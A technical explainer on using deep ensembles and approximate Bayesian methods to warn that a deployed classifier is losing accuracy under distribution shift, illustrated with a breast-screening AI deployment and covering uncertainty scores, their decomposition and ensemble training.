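# Deep ensembles and Bayesian approximations as warnings that a deployed model is getting worse

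## The problem of noticing lost accuracy without labels

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers measure its accuracy on labelled examples before release, but that figure stays valid only while the inputs in use resemble those examples. A difference between the two, called distribution shift, can lower accuracy. Comparing predictions with correct labels would reveal the drop, but the labels may arrive months late or never. Deep ensembles (several networks trained separately) and approximate Bayesian methods offer an indirect check. They produce several predictions for each input, and engineers can treat uncertainty or disagreement in these predictions as a warning that the classifier is getting worse.

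The problem arose in London with Google's AI system for breast screening. The system takes the four standard X-ray images from a woman's screening visit, computes a score for suspected cancer, and recommends recalling her for further tests if the score exceeds a threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running the system at 12 sites over the winter of 2023–24 without letting it influence anyone's care. The researchers had set the thresholds on images from around 2016. After about two weeks, the system's recall rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

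Nobody could yet check how many of the extra recalls were mistakes. British women attend screening every three years, and a cancer that the readers miss may be found only between visits or at the next one, so the full set of labels takes 39 months to collect. Labels available sooner overstate the system's accuracy. In a larger study of past screenings, Kelly and colleagues found that it caught 91.3% of the cancers that the original screening had detected, but only 54.1% once they included the cancers that emerged later. In London, the team therefore monitored the recall rate instead and adjusted the thresholds, which lowered the system's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

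Since 2016, clinics had adopted a newer scanner. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on it and 6.3% of those imaged on the previous one. Human readers had also become less likely to recall women, and the mix of patients varied from week to week. The old threshold no longer fitted, but the system still ranked cases well. In both the old and new data, a breast with cancer had a 0.98 probability of scoring higher than a breast without it, counting only cancers found at screening.

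### Which changes do harm

The new scanner causes covariate shift, a change in the inputs that doesn't change the relation between input and label. The same breast looks different in the images, but what counts as cancer is the same. A software update can also cause this shift, since different versions process the images differently, according to *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*.

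Label shift, or prevalence shift in medical papers, is a change in class frequencies. On the usual definition the images within each class look as they did before and only the proportions change. (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, instead hold fixed the probability of each label given the image. The two conditions generally conflict: where cancer becomes more common, the same ambiguous image is more likely to show cancer.)

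The relation between input and label can also change while the inputs stay the same, which is known as concept shift. If pathologists stopped counting some low-grade lesions as cancer, the same images would have different correct labels, and no score computed from the images could reveal the change.

Finally, some inputs belong to no known class. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from shifted inputs, which still have a correct answer among the classes. The two are easy to confuse. Google's system has rules that reject women with breast implants, missing views, and images below 3,000 × 2,000 pixels. But a woman with an implant either has cancer or does not, so her images are shifted inputs. A chest X-ray filed as a mammogram would be OOD.

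Covariate shift often does not hurt a model's performance. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to each later half-year. The data shifted over time, but performance barely changed. When they instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on mixtures that included patients of other ages, performance clearly fell.

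Label shift can move accuracy in either direction. In the study of past screenings, Google's system caught 54.1% of cancers and correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer. Since 1.7% of the women in that study had cancer, this works out at 93.6% correct answers overall. Doubling the share of cancers would lower accuracy to 92.9%, and halving it would raise accuracy, even though the system would treat every image exactly as before. Concept shift causes errors wherever the old answer has become wrong. Every available answer to an OOD input is wrong, but this lowers measured accuracy only if the measurement includes such inputs.

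A change in recall rate does not by itself show whether disease has become more common or the images have changed. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that new image characteristics can shift a model's outputs in much the same way as a rise in disease. Correcting for prevalence when a scanner caused the shift can badly distort the model's probabilities. Inputs can also change without affecting the outputs. In their mammography experiments with 250 exams, a test on the model's outputs detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, whereas tests on image features detected at least 80%, except when the features came from an untrained network. The changes that the output test missed were not necessarily failures, because the model graded breast density, and a scanner change that doesn't affect its grades may well be harmless.

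### Confidence, entropy and calibration

Most neural classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Practitioners read these numbers as class probabilities and the largest as the model's confidence. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. It is the sum of p log₂ p over the class probabilities p, with the sign reversed. With two classes, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.29 bits, 0.60 and 0.40 give 0.97 bits, and an even split gives the maximum of 1 bit.

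Nothing in the softmax makes a confidence of 0.95 correspond to being right 95% of the time. Calibration is the degree to which it does. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts predictions into buckets by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bucket, and averages the gaps, weighting each bucket by its share of the inputs. Suppose a clinic runs a classifier on 100 scans before it replaces its scanner and on 100 scans afterwards, with these invented results:

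| Confidence | Scans | Correct, old scanner | Correct, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 76 | 64 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 10 |

On the old scanner, accuracy matches confidence in both rows (76 of 80 is 95%, 12 of 20 is 60%), so the ECE is zero. On the new one, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14. Overall accuracy has dropped from 88% to 74%, but average confidence is still 0.88 and average entropy is still 0.42 bits, so an engineer who watched only those two averages would miss the drop. The rise in ECE would reveal the problem, but the clinic lacks the labels needed to compute it.

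Ideally, according to Ovadia and colleagues (2019), entropy rises as accuracy falls, and a model that was well calibrated on ordinary data stays well calibrated. Average confidence would then track accuracy without any labels. Their own tests went against the second part. They distorted photographs with blur, noise and similar corruptions, and examined temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by one number tuned on held-out data. With this correction, ECE was low on mildly distorted images but rose much higher as the distortion grew. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still describe calibration on ordinary data as a weak predictor of behaviour under shift.

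ECE has flaws even where labels exist. Its value depends on how the evaluator draws the buckets, and a useless model can get a perfect score. Since 98.3% of the women in the study of past screenings had no cancer, a program that answered "no cancer, 98.3%" for all of them would have an ECE of zero and would never find a tumour.

### Why disagreement looked like a better signal

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. When a tumour behind dense tissue leaves hardly any trace on the X-ray, every well-fitted model should give a similar, intermediate probability, and more training images of the same kind would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and enough further data would rule out most of them.

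That is the reason to use epistemic uncertainty as a warning of shift. Models that fit the training data well give similar answers on images from the old scanner, but they can disagree on images unlike any in the training set, because the training data don't constrain their answers there. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore describe OOD inputs as those where epistemic uncertainty should be highest, and the same reasoning applies, less strongly, to shifted inputs. A single model's entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so a week with many dense-breasted patients could look the same as a week with an unfamiliar scanner. Using several models makes it possible to separate the two, because the entropy of their average prediction splits into a part that reflects each model's own uncertainty and a part that reflects their disagreement.

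Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the separation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of models and the features they receive. A faint change in the tissue may be impossible to interpret for a model that receives only today's images but clear to one that also receives the images from three years ago. A bigger problem is that the argument shows only that models can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, not that they will disagree where they are wrong.

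### One strange scan, a batch estimate, an alarm

A warning system in the London clinics could do any of three jobs. It could flag a single strange input, such as the misfiled chest X-ray, for a person to handle. It could estimate accuracy on a batch, such as the share of this month's recommendations that are correct. Or it could raise an alarm for a batch, a yes-or-no decision that the classifier has probably got worse and somebody should step in. Kelly and colleagues did the third job by hand, without any measure of uncertainty. They aimed to keep the system's recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's. A more elaborate alarm has to improve on this simple check, although most deployments do not have a human reading every case in parallel.

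Methods for flagging single inputs are usually judged by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random OOD input as stranger than a random normal one, with 0.5 as chance. (The 0.98 for Google's system is also an AUROC, for distinguishing breasts with cancer from those without.) FPR@95 is the share of one group that wrongly passes when the threshold is set so that 95% of the other group, commonly the normal inputs, correctly pass; lower is better. Accuracy estimates are judged by how many percentage points they are from the true accuracy.

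Two rates measure how well an alarm works. The detection rate is how often it sounds when the shift is harmful, and the false-alarm rate is how often it sounds when the shift is harmless. Estimating either rate takes many batches, because each batch yields only one yes or no. Roschewitz and colleagues, for example, draw 200 batches for every setting they test.

A score that detects shifted images with a high AUROC can still make a poor alarm for lost accuracy. Suppose a score separates new-scanner images from old ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but the classifier is equally accurate on both. An alarm built on that score will sound for every new-scanner batch and be wrong every time. Conversely, a batch average can reveal a shift even when the AUROC is low. If a shift raises a score by 0.36 standard deviations on average, and the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the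 AUROC is only 0.6, too low to judge a single scan. Yet the average over 250 independent scans would be more than five standard errors above its usual level. Real batches are harder to judge than this calculation suggests, because patients do not arrive as independent draws from a fixed population. The weekly swings in London, for example, would set off some false alarms that the calculation does not account for.

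Relative Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and researchers developed it to flag OOD inputs that resemble the known classes. Nguyen and colleagues turned it into a batch alarm with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. They tested it on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected set of small photographs on which classifiers trained on the original CIFAR-10 set do worse. With 50 photographs per batch, the alarm sounded 4% of the time, less than the rate allowed for false alarms, while one based on a deep ensemble sounded 68% of the time. On tissue slides from a different hospital, the distance alarm sounded 89% of the time and the ensemble alarm 82%. The 10% allowance applies only to batches with no shift. These two datasets can't be used to measure how often either alarm would sound for a harmless shift, because the classifier does get worse on both.

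## How several predictions become one score

Five networks given the same mammogram produce five sets of class probabilities, which a warning system has to reduce to one number. The usual choices are predictive entropy, average member entropy, mutual information, the variance of the class probabilities, and the disagreement rate. A "member" can be a separately trained network or one sample of a single network's weights, since the formulas are the same for both.

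### The formulas

Let M be the number of members, K the number of classes, and pₘₖ the probability that member m gives to class k. The average prediction q gives class k the probability

qₖ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ

Predictive entropy is the entropy of this average:

H(q) = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

Average member entropy reverses the two steps. It computes the entropy of each member's prediction, then averages over the members: (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

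Mutual information is predictive entropy minus average member entropy. Defined like that, the statement that predictive entropy equals average member entropy plus mutual information is trivial. It takes a short derivation to see that the difference measures disagreement, and Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, give one. Since q is an average over members, H(q) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ ln qₖ. Replacing ln qₖ with ln pₘₖ − ln(pₘₖ/qₖ) separates the sum into two parts:

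H(q) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ ln(pₘₖ/qₖ)

For each member, the sum over classes in the last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far that member's prediction is from the average prediction. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. The mean of these divergences over the members is also called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To see why the score is called "mutual information", suppose someone picks a member at random, draws a class from its probabilities, and tells you only the class. Mutual information is how much you learn from the class, on average, about which member it came from.

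The variance score adds up, over the classes, how much the members' probabilities vary:

V = Σₖ (1/M) Σₘ (pₘₖ − qₖ)²

Abe and colleagues show that when uncertainty is measured by 1 − Σₖ pₖ² instead of entropy, the uncertainty of the average prediction equals the members' average uncertainty plus V. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call V "label-wise variance" in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* and credit it to *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024).

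The disagreement rate compares only the members' chosen classes, not their probabilities. For two members, it is the fraction of inputs on which they choose different classes. With more members, an evaluator can average it over all pairs.

### Two members, two classes

The table gives the scores, in nats where they are entropies, for pairs of predictions on a single input.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Variance | Chosen classes |
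|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.480 | differ |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | same |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | differ |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.539 | 0.372 | 0.167 | 0.097 | same |

Predictive entropy is the same when two members both give (0.5, 0.5) as when they predict opposite classes with equally high confidence, because both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5). Mutual information distinguishes the two cases. None of the formulas in the table includes the correct label, so no score can show whether two members that both give (0.99, 0.01) are right.

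Mutual information also has a ceiling of ln K minus average member entropy, because predictive entropy can't exceed ln K, its value when the average prediction is spread evenly over the K classes. Suppose one member gives (0.7, 0.3) and the other (0.3, 0.7). They choose different classes, but each has an entropy of 0.611, so their mutual information is only 0.082 nats, about an eighth of the score for two members that confidently contradict each other. Blur that pushes every member towards even probabilities can therefore lower mutual information while the classifier gets worse. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute mutual information's poor results in their tests on out-of-distribution photographs to this effect.

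The number of members, M, sets a second limit of ln M, because the drawn class can't provide more information than knowing which member it came from. With five members, this limit is 1.61 nats, however many classes there are.

Mutual information and variance usually rise together, but they weight rare classes differently. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that with enough training data, mutual information is approximately half the sum, over the classes, of each class's variance divided by its true probability. The same variance therefore gives higher mutual information when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Two members that predict a 1% and a 9% chance of cancer have the same variance as two that predict 46% and 54%, but their mutual information is six times as high (0.019 against 0.003 nats). In screening, where nearly every woman is healthy, the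 two scores could flag quite different scans.

### What averages and class choices leave out

To monitor a batch, an engineer usually averages a score over its inputs. The entropy terms still add up after averaging, but the average doesn't show which inputs the members disagree on. Suppose two members predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) on 10 of 100 scans and agree exactly on the other 90. Their average mutual information is 0.064 nats. If they instead predicted (0.68, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.68) on all 100 scans, the average would be 0.066 nats. The first pattern could come from a single faulty machine and the second from a slight change everywhere, which call for different responses. Rises on some inputs can also cancel falls on others. Keeping the scores of individual scans, or at least their distribution, avoids both problems.

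The disagreement rate separates these two batches, at 10% and 100%. But in the table, (0.51, 0.49) against (0.49, 0.51) counts as a disagreement, although the predictions are almost identical, while (0.99, 0.01) against (0.55, 0.45) counts as agreement. If a new scanner moved the second member from 0.99 to 0.55 on every image, the disagreement rate would stay at zero.

When each input has one correct class, the average error rate of two ensemble members is at least half their disagreement rate, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they choose different classes. Low disagreement does not guarantee low error, because both members can make the same mistake.

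### Predicting a number instead of a class

Some networks predict a quantity, such as breast density as a percentage. Each member can output a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² that describes the noise it predicts around that mean. The total variance then splits as

total variance = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the members' means. The first term is the mean predicted variance, and the second is the variance of the means. If one member predicts a density of 20% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and another predicts 30% with a standard deviation of 4, the terms are 12.5 and 25, for a total of 37.5. There's no ceiling here. Members that all predict a lot of noise can still have means that lie arbitrarily far apart.

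Abe and colleagues used a Gaussian process, for which both terms can be computed exactly, to show how the split ideally behaves. They fitted it to 25 points on one stretch of a line and used it to predict values on the neighbouring stretch, where it had no data. The variance of the means was much larger there, even among predictions with the same noise variance.

### Does the split separate noise from ignorance?

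Many researchers read average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the data) and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty (ignorance of the right model). As *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents the argument, fixing one model removes all doubt about the model, so any entropy left in its prediction must be aleatoric. Since nobody knows which model is right, one averages this entropy over the candidate models. The rest of the predictive entropy is then epistemic.

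Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept that total entropy is the sum of mutual information and average member entropy, but reject labelling the two parts epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If a very large number of members give probabilities for cancer spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common way to represent knowing nothing, epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum. Yet mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and average member entropy is 0.72 bits. If half the members instead give exactly 0 and the other half exactly 1, mutual information rises to its maximum of 1 bit, even though ruling out every value in between represents more knowledge. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between members rather than ignorance.

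Wimmer and colleagues object that average member entropy reflects the members' lack of knowledge as well as the noise in the data. Members that have learned from too little data estimate the noise badly, and the average of their entropies is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. When Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on increasing fractions of the same datasets, average member entropy fell in three of four cases, although the noise in the data stayed the same. They also question whether epistemic uncertainty and noise should add up to total uncertainty. Before any learning, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, they are then equal, which leaves nothing for noise even when the labels are noisy.

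The objection to mutual information matters less for an alarm than for a theory of uncertainty, since disagreement between members may be exactly what an engineer wants to detect. But the usual interpretation of mutual information and average member entropy can still mislead. If average member entropy rises after a scanner change while mutual information stays flat, the standard interpretation would be that the new images are merely noisier and that retraining won't help. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons. Both terms rose for a deep ensemble, but for a Laplace approximation, which samples weights around a single trained network, almost all of the increase was in mutual information. Neither method had been trained on irregular polygons, so the split between the two terms depended on the method as well as on the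 images.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, attribute the problem to the average prediction. Mutual information compares each member's prediction with the average as if the average were the truth, but when members contradict each other, the average may be a prediction that no plausible model makes. They instead take the mean KL divergence between pairs of members. This measure did better than mutual information in seven of eight comparisons on unusual photographs, but it does not resolve the problem in Wimmer and colleagues' main example. The score for complete ignorance rises from 0.28 to 0.72 bits, but the score for two certain but opposite predictions becomes infinite, so conflict still scores higher than ignorance.

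Another answer, from *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), is to define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of whichever model makes the predictions, and epistemic uncertainty as the extra uncertainty from using that model instead of the true one. If a clinic acts on one network and runs the others only as checks, the aleatoric part is that network's own entropy, and the epistemic part is its divergence from the others. These definitions fit a deployed classifier better than a score that treats all members alike.

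Wimmer and colleagues also suggest no longer using probability distributions to represent ignorance. A credal set, for example, keeps only the range of the members' probabilities for each class. With two classes, the width of that range can serve as the score. It reaches its maximum of 1 under complete ignorance, as Wimmer and colleagues want, but also when one member's probability for a class is 1 and another's is 0. Wang and colleagues computed scores for both representations from the same predictions and found that neither representation was better with every score.

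Jain and Bates offer a partial defence of mutual information. Their formula shows that it shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of training data, as reducible uncertainty should. However, the proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities and that there is enough data to get close to it. A deep ensemble also captures only variation from random choices in training, and misses how the predictions would change with a different training sample.

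Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can't cover all the quantities researchers use them for. "Aleatoric" alone has meant the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, average member entropy, and the entropy that would remain after unlimited training. They treat average member entropy as only an estimate of the entropy that would remain, and mutual information as an estimate of the entropy that more data would remove. In simulations simple enough for exact calculation, the second estimate could be far off when there were few data points. They also criticise a claim in an influential 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on inputs unlike the training data. Someone who left average member entropy out of an alarm because of that claim could discard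 a useful signal.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision and the loss a wrong choice would cause. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, assuming the model's probabilities are correct. Squared-error loss gives variance, and logarithmic loss gives entropy. If every wrong class incurs the same loss, as in measuring accuracy, uncertainty is one minus the ensemble's confidence, meaning the highest probability in its average prediction. Confidence can stay level while accuracy falls, as in the invented scanner example, so they insist on checking a model against outside data.

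## Deep ensembles

The networks in a deep ensemble are trained separately, usually with the same architecture and training set. Researchers had long combined networks this way to raise accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed using these ensembles to measure uncertainty.

### The procedure

1. Choose a loss that is lowest, on average, when a network outputs the true probabilities. Statisticians call such a loss a proper scoring rule.
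2. Give each of M networks its own random starting weights. The recommended M is 5.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order for each.
4. Optionally, train on a slightly altered copy of each example as well (adversarial training).
5. Average the networks' predicted probabilities with equal weights.

The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is already a proper scoring rule. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. Suppose that 70% of a group of similar-looking scans show cancer. A network that outputs 0.7 for all of them has an average loss of 0.611, while one that outputs 0.9 has an average loss of 0.765.

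The choice of loss matters more when networks predict a quantity. A network trained to minimise squared error outputs only a single number, so the ensemble's only measure of uncertainty is the spread between its members' predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues built 80% intervals from the spread of five such networks on a dataset of song release years. The intervals contained the right answer only 20% of the time, because the spread leaves out the noise in the data. They got well-calibrated intervals by having each network output a mean μ and a variance σ², and training it to minimise ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), where y is the correct value.

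Adversarial training shifts every pixel of a training image by 1% of its range, in whichever direction would increase the loss. The network trains on both the altered and the original image, with the same label, which makes its predictions change less abruptly around the training examples. This improved results on handwritten digits at every ensemble size. On photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

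### The first tests on unfamiliar classes

The claim that ensembles detect inputs unlike their training data (OOD inputs) goes back to three tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. They trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, trained others on house numbers and tested them on photographs of objects, and trained a third set on the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on ImageNet's other pictures.

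On the letters, predictive entropy rose with the number of networks in the ensemble. It rose much more slowly for Monte Carlo dropout, which gets several predictions from one network by switching off random units. Monte Carlo dropout still labeled some letters as digits with almost complete confidence. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

A further test mixed digits with letters and counted only the predictions above a chosen confidence threshold. Every answer to a letter is wrong, so accuracy above the threshold shows how well confidence filters out the letters. With dropout, accuracy was low even at high thresholds, and the ensembles did much better.

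Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented these results as histograms and curves, without an AUROC or a detection rate, so it is hard to tell how reliably an ensemble would flag a single letter. Their ImageNet error rates cover only familiar classes. One network misclassified 22.2% of the test photographs, five together 19.1%, and ten together 18.7%. The histograms also show predictive entropy, which can rise even when the networks agree. Showing letters to a digit classifier is also a much cruder test than giving a breast-screening system images from a new scanner.

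### Why networks trained on the same data differ

Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss. Many settings of the weights fit the data well, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, varied the starting weights and the data order separately. Both made the predictions differ, but the starting weights mattered more, so members that start from the same pretrained network lose part of the stronger source of variation. Even with the same starting weights and data order, two runs on a graphics processor gave slightly different predictions, whereas runs on a TPU, Google's AI chip, gave identical ones.

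Earlier work found that the loss rises steeply along a straight line between the weights of two separately trained networks, but curved paths of low loss connect them. Fort and colleagues confirmed that accuracy stays almost constant along such a path while the predictions change, so two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual images.

Fort and colleagues measured how much networks differ by comparing their predictions rather than their weights, because different weights can produce the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the output. They compared separate training runs with snapshots from a single run and with networks sampled around one run's final weights. To sample, they moved the weights in random directions, applied dropout, or drew from two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to the weights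 from late in training. These samplers represent the many approximate Bayesian methods that explore only the area around one solution.

Each sampled network's score was its disagreement rate with the original network divided by its own error rate, because a less accurate network has more room to disagree. Suppose two networks are each 90% accurate on ten classes and make their mistakes independently. Exactly one of them is right on 18% of inputs, and both are wrong but give different answers on another 0.9%. Their disagreement rate is 18.9%, which gives a score of 1.89. A sampler that only flips some of the original network's answers at random can't create disagreement without losing accuracy. Separately trained networks combined disagreement with accuracy better than any of the samplers, and their advantage was larger on harder problems and with more powerful networks. They still disagreed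 less than they would if their mistakes were independent, so they share some of their errors.

The difference was also large on OOD inputs. Fort and colleagues showed house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, took five networks from each method, and measured how far their predictions were from the average prediction. The divergence was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.155 for random directions, 0.153 for snapshots of one run, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two Gaussians. (Their formula adds up the members' KL divergences instead of averaging them, which would make these values five times the mutual information. The ratios between methods are the same either way.)

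High disagreement on strange inputs is useful as a warning only if disagreement on ordinary inputs is lower. Fort and colleagues also distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, and found that the distortion increased disagreement between separate runs more than disagreement between samples.

### What members miss by sharing their data

Bagging, an older way to make members differ, trains each one on a bootstrap sample of N examples drawn with replacement from the N available. A sample misses a given example with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37% when N is large, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Losing that data is worthwhile for a method that always reaches the same solution from the same data, because its members would otherwise be identical. Neural networks already differ without bagging, and they usually do better with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found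 that bagging made their ensembles worse.

But the bootstrap, unlike random starting weights, indicates how much a prediction depends on which patients happened to be in the training set, because the differences between resampled datasets approximate those between fresh datasets from the same source. The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, so all five can agree on a scan even if a different sample of patients would have led them to another answer.

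Jain and Bates measured how much this leaves out. They made several copies of a training set, gave the examples different random weights in each copy, and trained an ensemble on every copy. The mutual information across all the networks then splits into two parts:

- The data part is the entropy of the overall average prediction minus the mean entropy of the separate ensembles' predictions. It measures disagreement between ensembles trained on different copies.
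- The training part is the average mutual information within each ensemble, whose members differ only in their random choices during training.

They also trained an ordinary deep ensemble on the original data. The first two columns of numbers below are slopes of lines fitted to the scores of individual test inputs. The last column is a rough calculation from those slopes.

| Task | Data part relative to training part | Ordinary ensemble relative to training part | Share of total captured by ordinary ensemble |
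|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 | 78% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 | 61% |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 54% |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 | 62% |

Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because randomness in training accounts for most of the epistemic uncertainty. They judge the ensemble in frequentist terms, by how much predictions would vary if someone repeated the data collection and training. The ordinary ensemble captured the smallest share of this uncertainty on skin lesions, the only medical task, which had just 900 training images. The theory behind the calculation is also weakest there because it needs plenty of data. It also assumes that only one setting of the weights gives the right predictions, which is false for any network whose hidden units can be swapped without changing its predictions.

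### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

In the Bayesian account, keeping the training set fixed is not a flaw. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights θ before seeing any data. It multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed data D under each setting of the weights, and rescales the result to get the posterior. The ideal prediction for an input x averages over every possible setting:

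p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This integral is intractable for neural networks, but averaging over K weight settings drawn from the posterior would approximate it. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) explain why a deep ensemble resembles such an average in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, acts like a Gaussian prior, so training with it leads each network to a peak of the posterior. Averaging K networks therefore amounts to replacing the whole posterior with K equally weighted points.

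However, a set of peaks differs from a true random sample, which would also include settings around each peak, with more around a broad peak than a narrow one of the same height. Gillis and Trappenberg say the method lacks the formal justification of traditional Bayesian approaches, although they credit a 2023 paper by Wild and colleagues with linking the two more rigorously. They also describe a variant by Pearce and colleagues that pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior, which makes the ensemble a form of approximate Bayesian inference.

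Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is right and gives that model more weight as data accumulate, whereas an ensemble keeps combining its members, which can work better when none of them is right. They also noted that even exact Bayesian averaging has no guarantee under distribution shift.

The two accounts suggest different improvements. If an ensemble's main omission is variation in the data, the remedy is to vary the data. If the omission is the spread around each peak, members that are themselves Bayesian networks should do better. Jordahn and colleagues tested the latter idea on photographs, film-review sentences and molecules. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, then added a distribution of weights around each. One method, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to weights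 visited during further training. Another applies a Laplace approximation to the last layer only. They scored predictions by the average log probability of the correct answer, where values closer to zero are better for the classifiers. These are the results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Members | Measure | Plain networks | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
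| 1 | Log probability | −1.022 | −0.960 | −0.997 |
| 1 | ECE | 0.066 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 5 | Log probability | −0.799 | −0.802 | −0.813 |
| 5 | ECE | 0.034 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| 20 | Log probability | −0.755 | −0.772 | −0.779 |
| 20 | ECE | 0.049 | 0.079 | 0.082 |

Jordahn and colleagues found that adding a spread around each member helped a single network but harmed larger ensembles on familiar data. Fort and colleagues had found that sampling around each member added to the benefit of ensembling, but they tested smaller ensembles and a narrower range of tasks. The harm may have arisen because Jordahn and colleagues tuned each Bayesian network to give good probabilities by itself, and averaging well-calibrated networks can produce an underconfident ensemble. The approximations are also crude. Shrinking the spread around each member improved the score in nearly every case they examined. Weighting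 the members unequally would not have helped, because the best weights they found were almost exactly equal.

Ensembles of Bayesian networks had a higher AUROC for OOD inputs, but Jordahn and colleagues call the advantage "a very small margin" for ensembles with ten or more members. No single method was best on every dataset. Bayesian ensembles could still suit a clinic that uses them only for monitoring and gets its recommendations from another model, since their slightly worse predictions on familiar scans would then matter less. But the clinic would have to tune the additional settings carefully, and Jordahn and colleagues doubt that such a small gain justifies the effort.

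### Training members to disagree

If disagreement is the warning signal, one option is to train ensembles to disagree more. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, using 574 ensembles across six architectures and four photograph datasets. They changed the training loss to reward or penalise disagreement, using four measures of it, including mutual information.

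Their analysis starts from the identity that the ensemble's loss equals the members' average loss minus a diversity term, which is zero when all members make the same prediction. More diversity therefore lowers the ensemble's loss as long as the members' average loss rises by less than the diversity term does.

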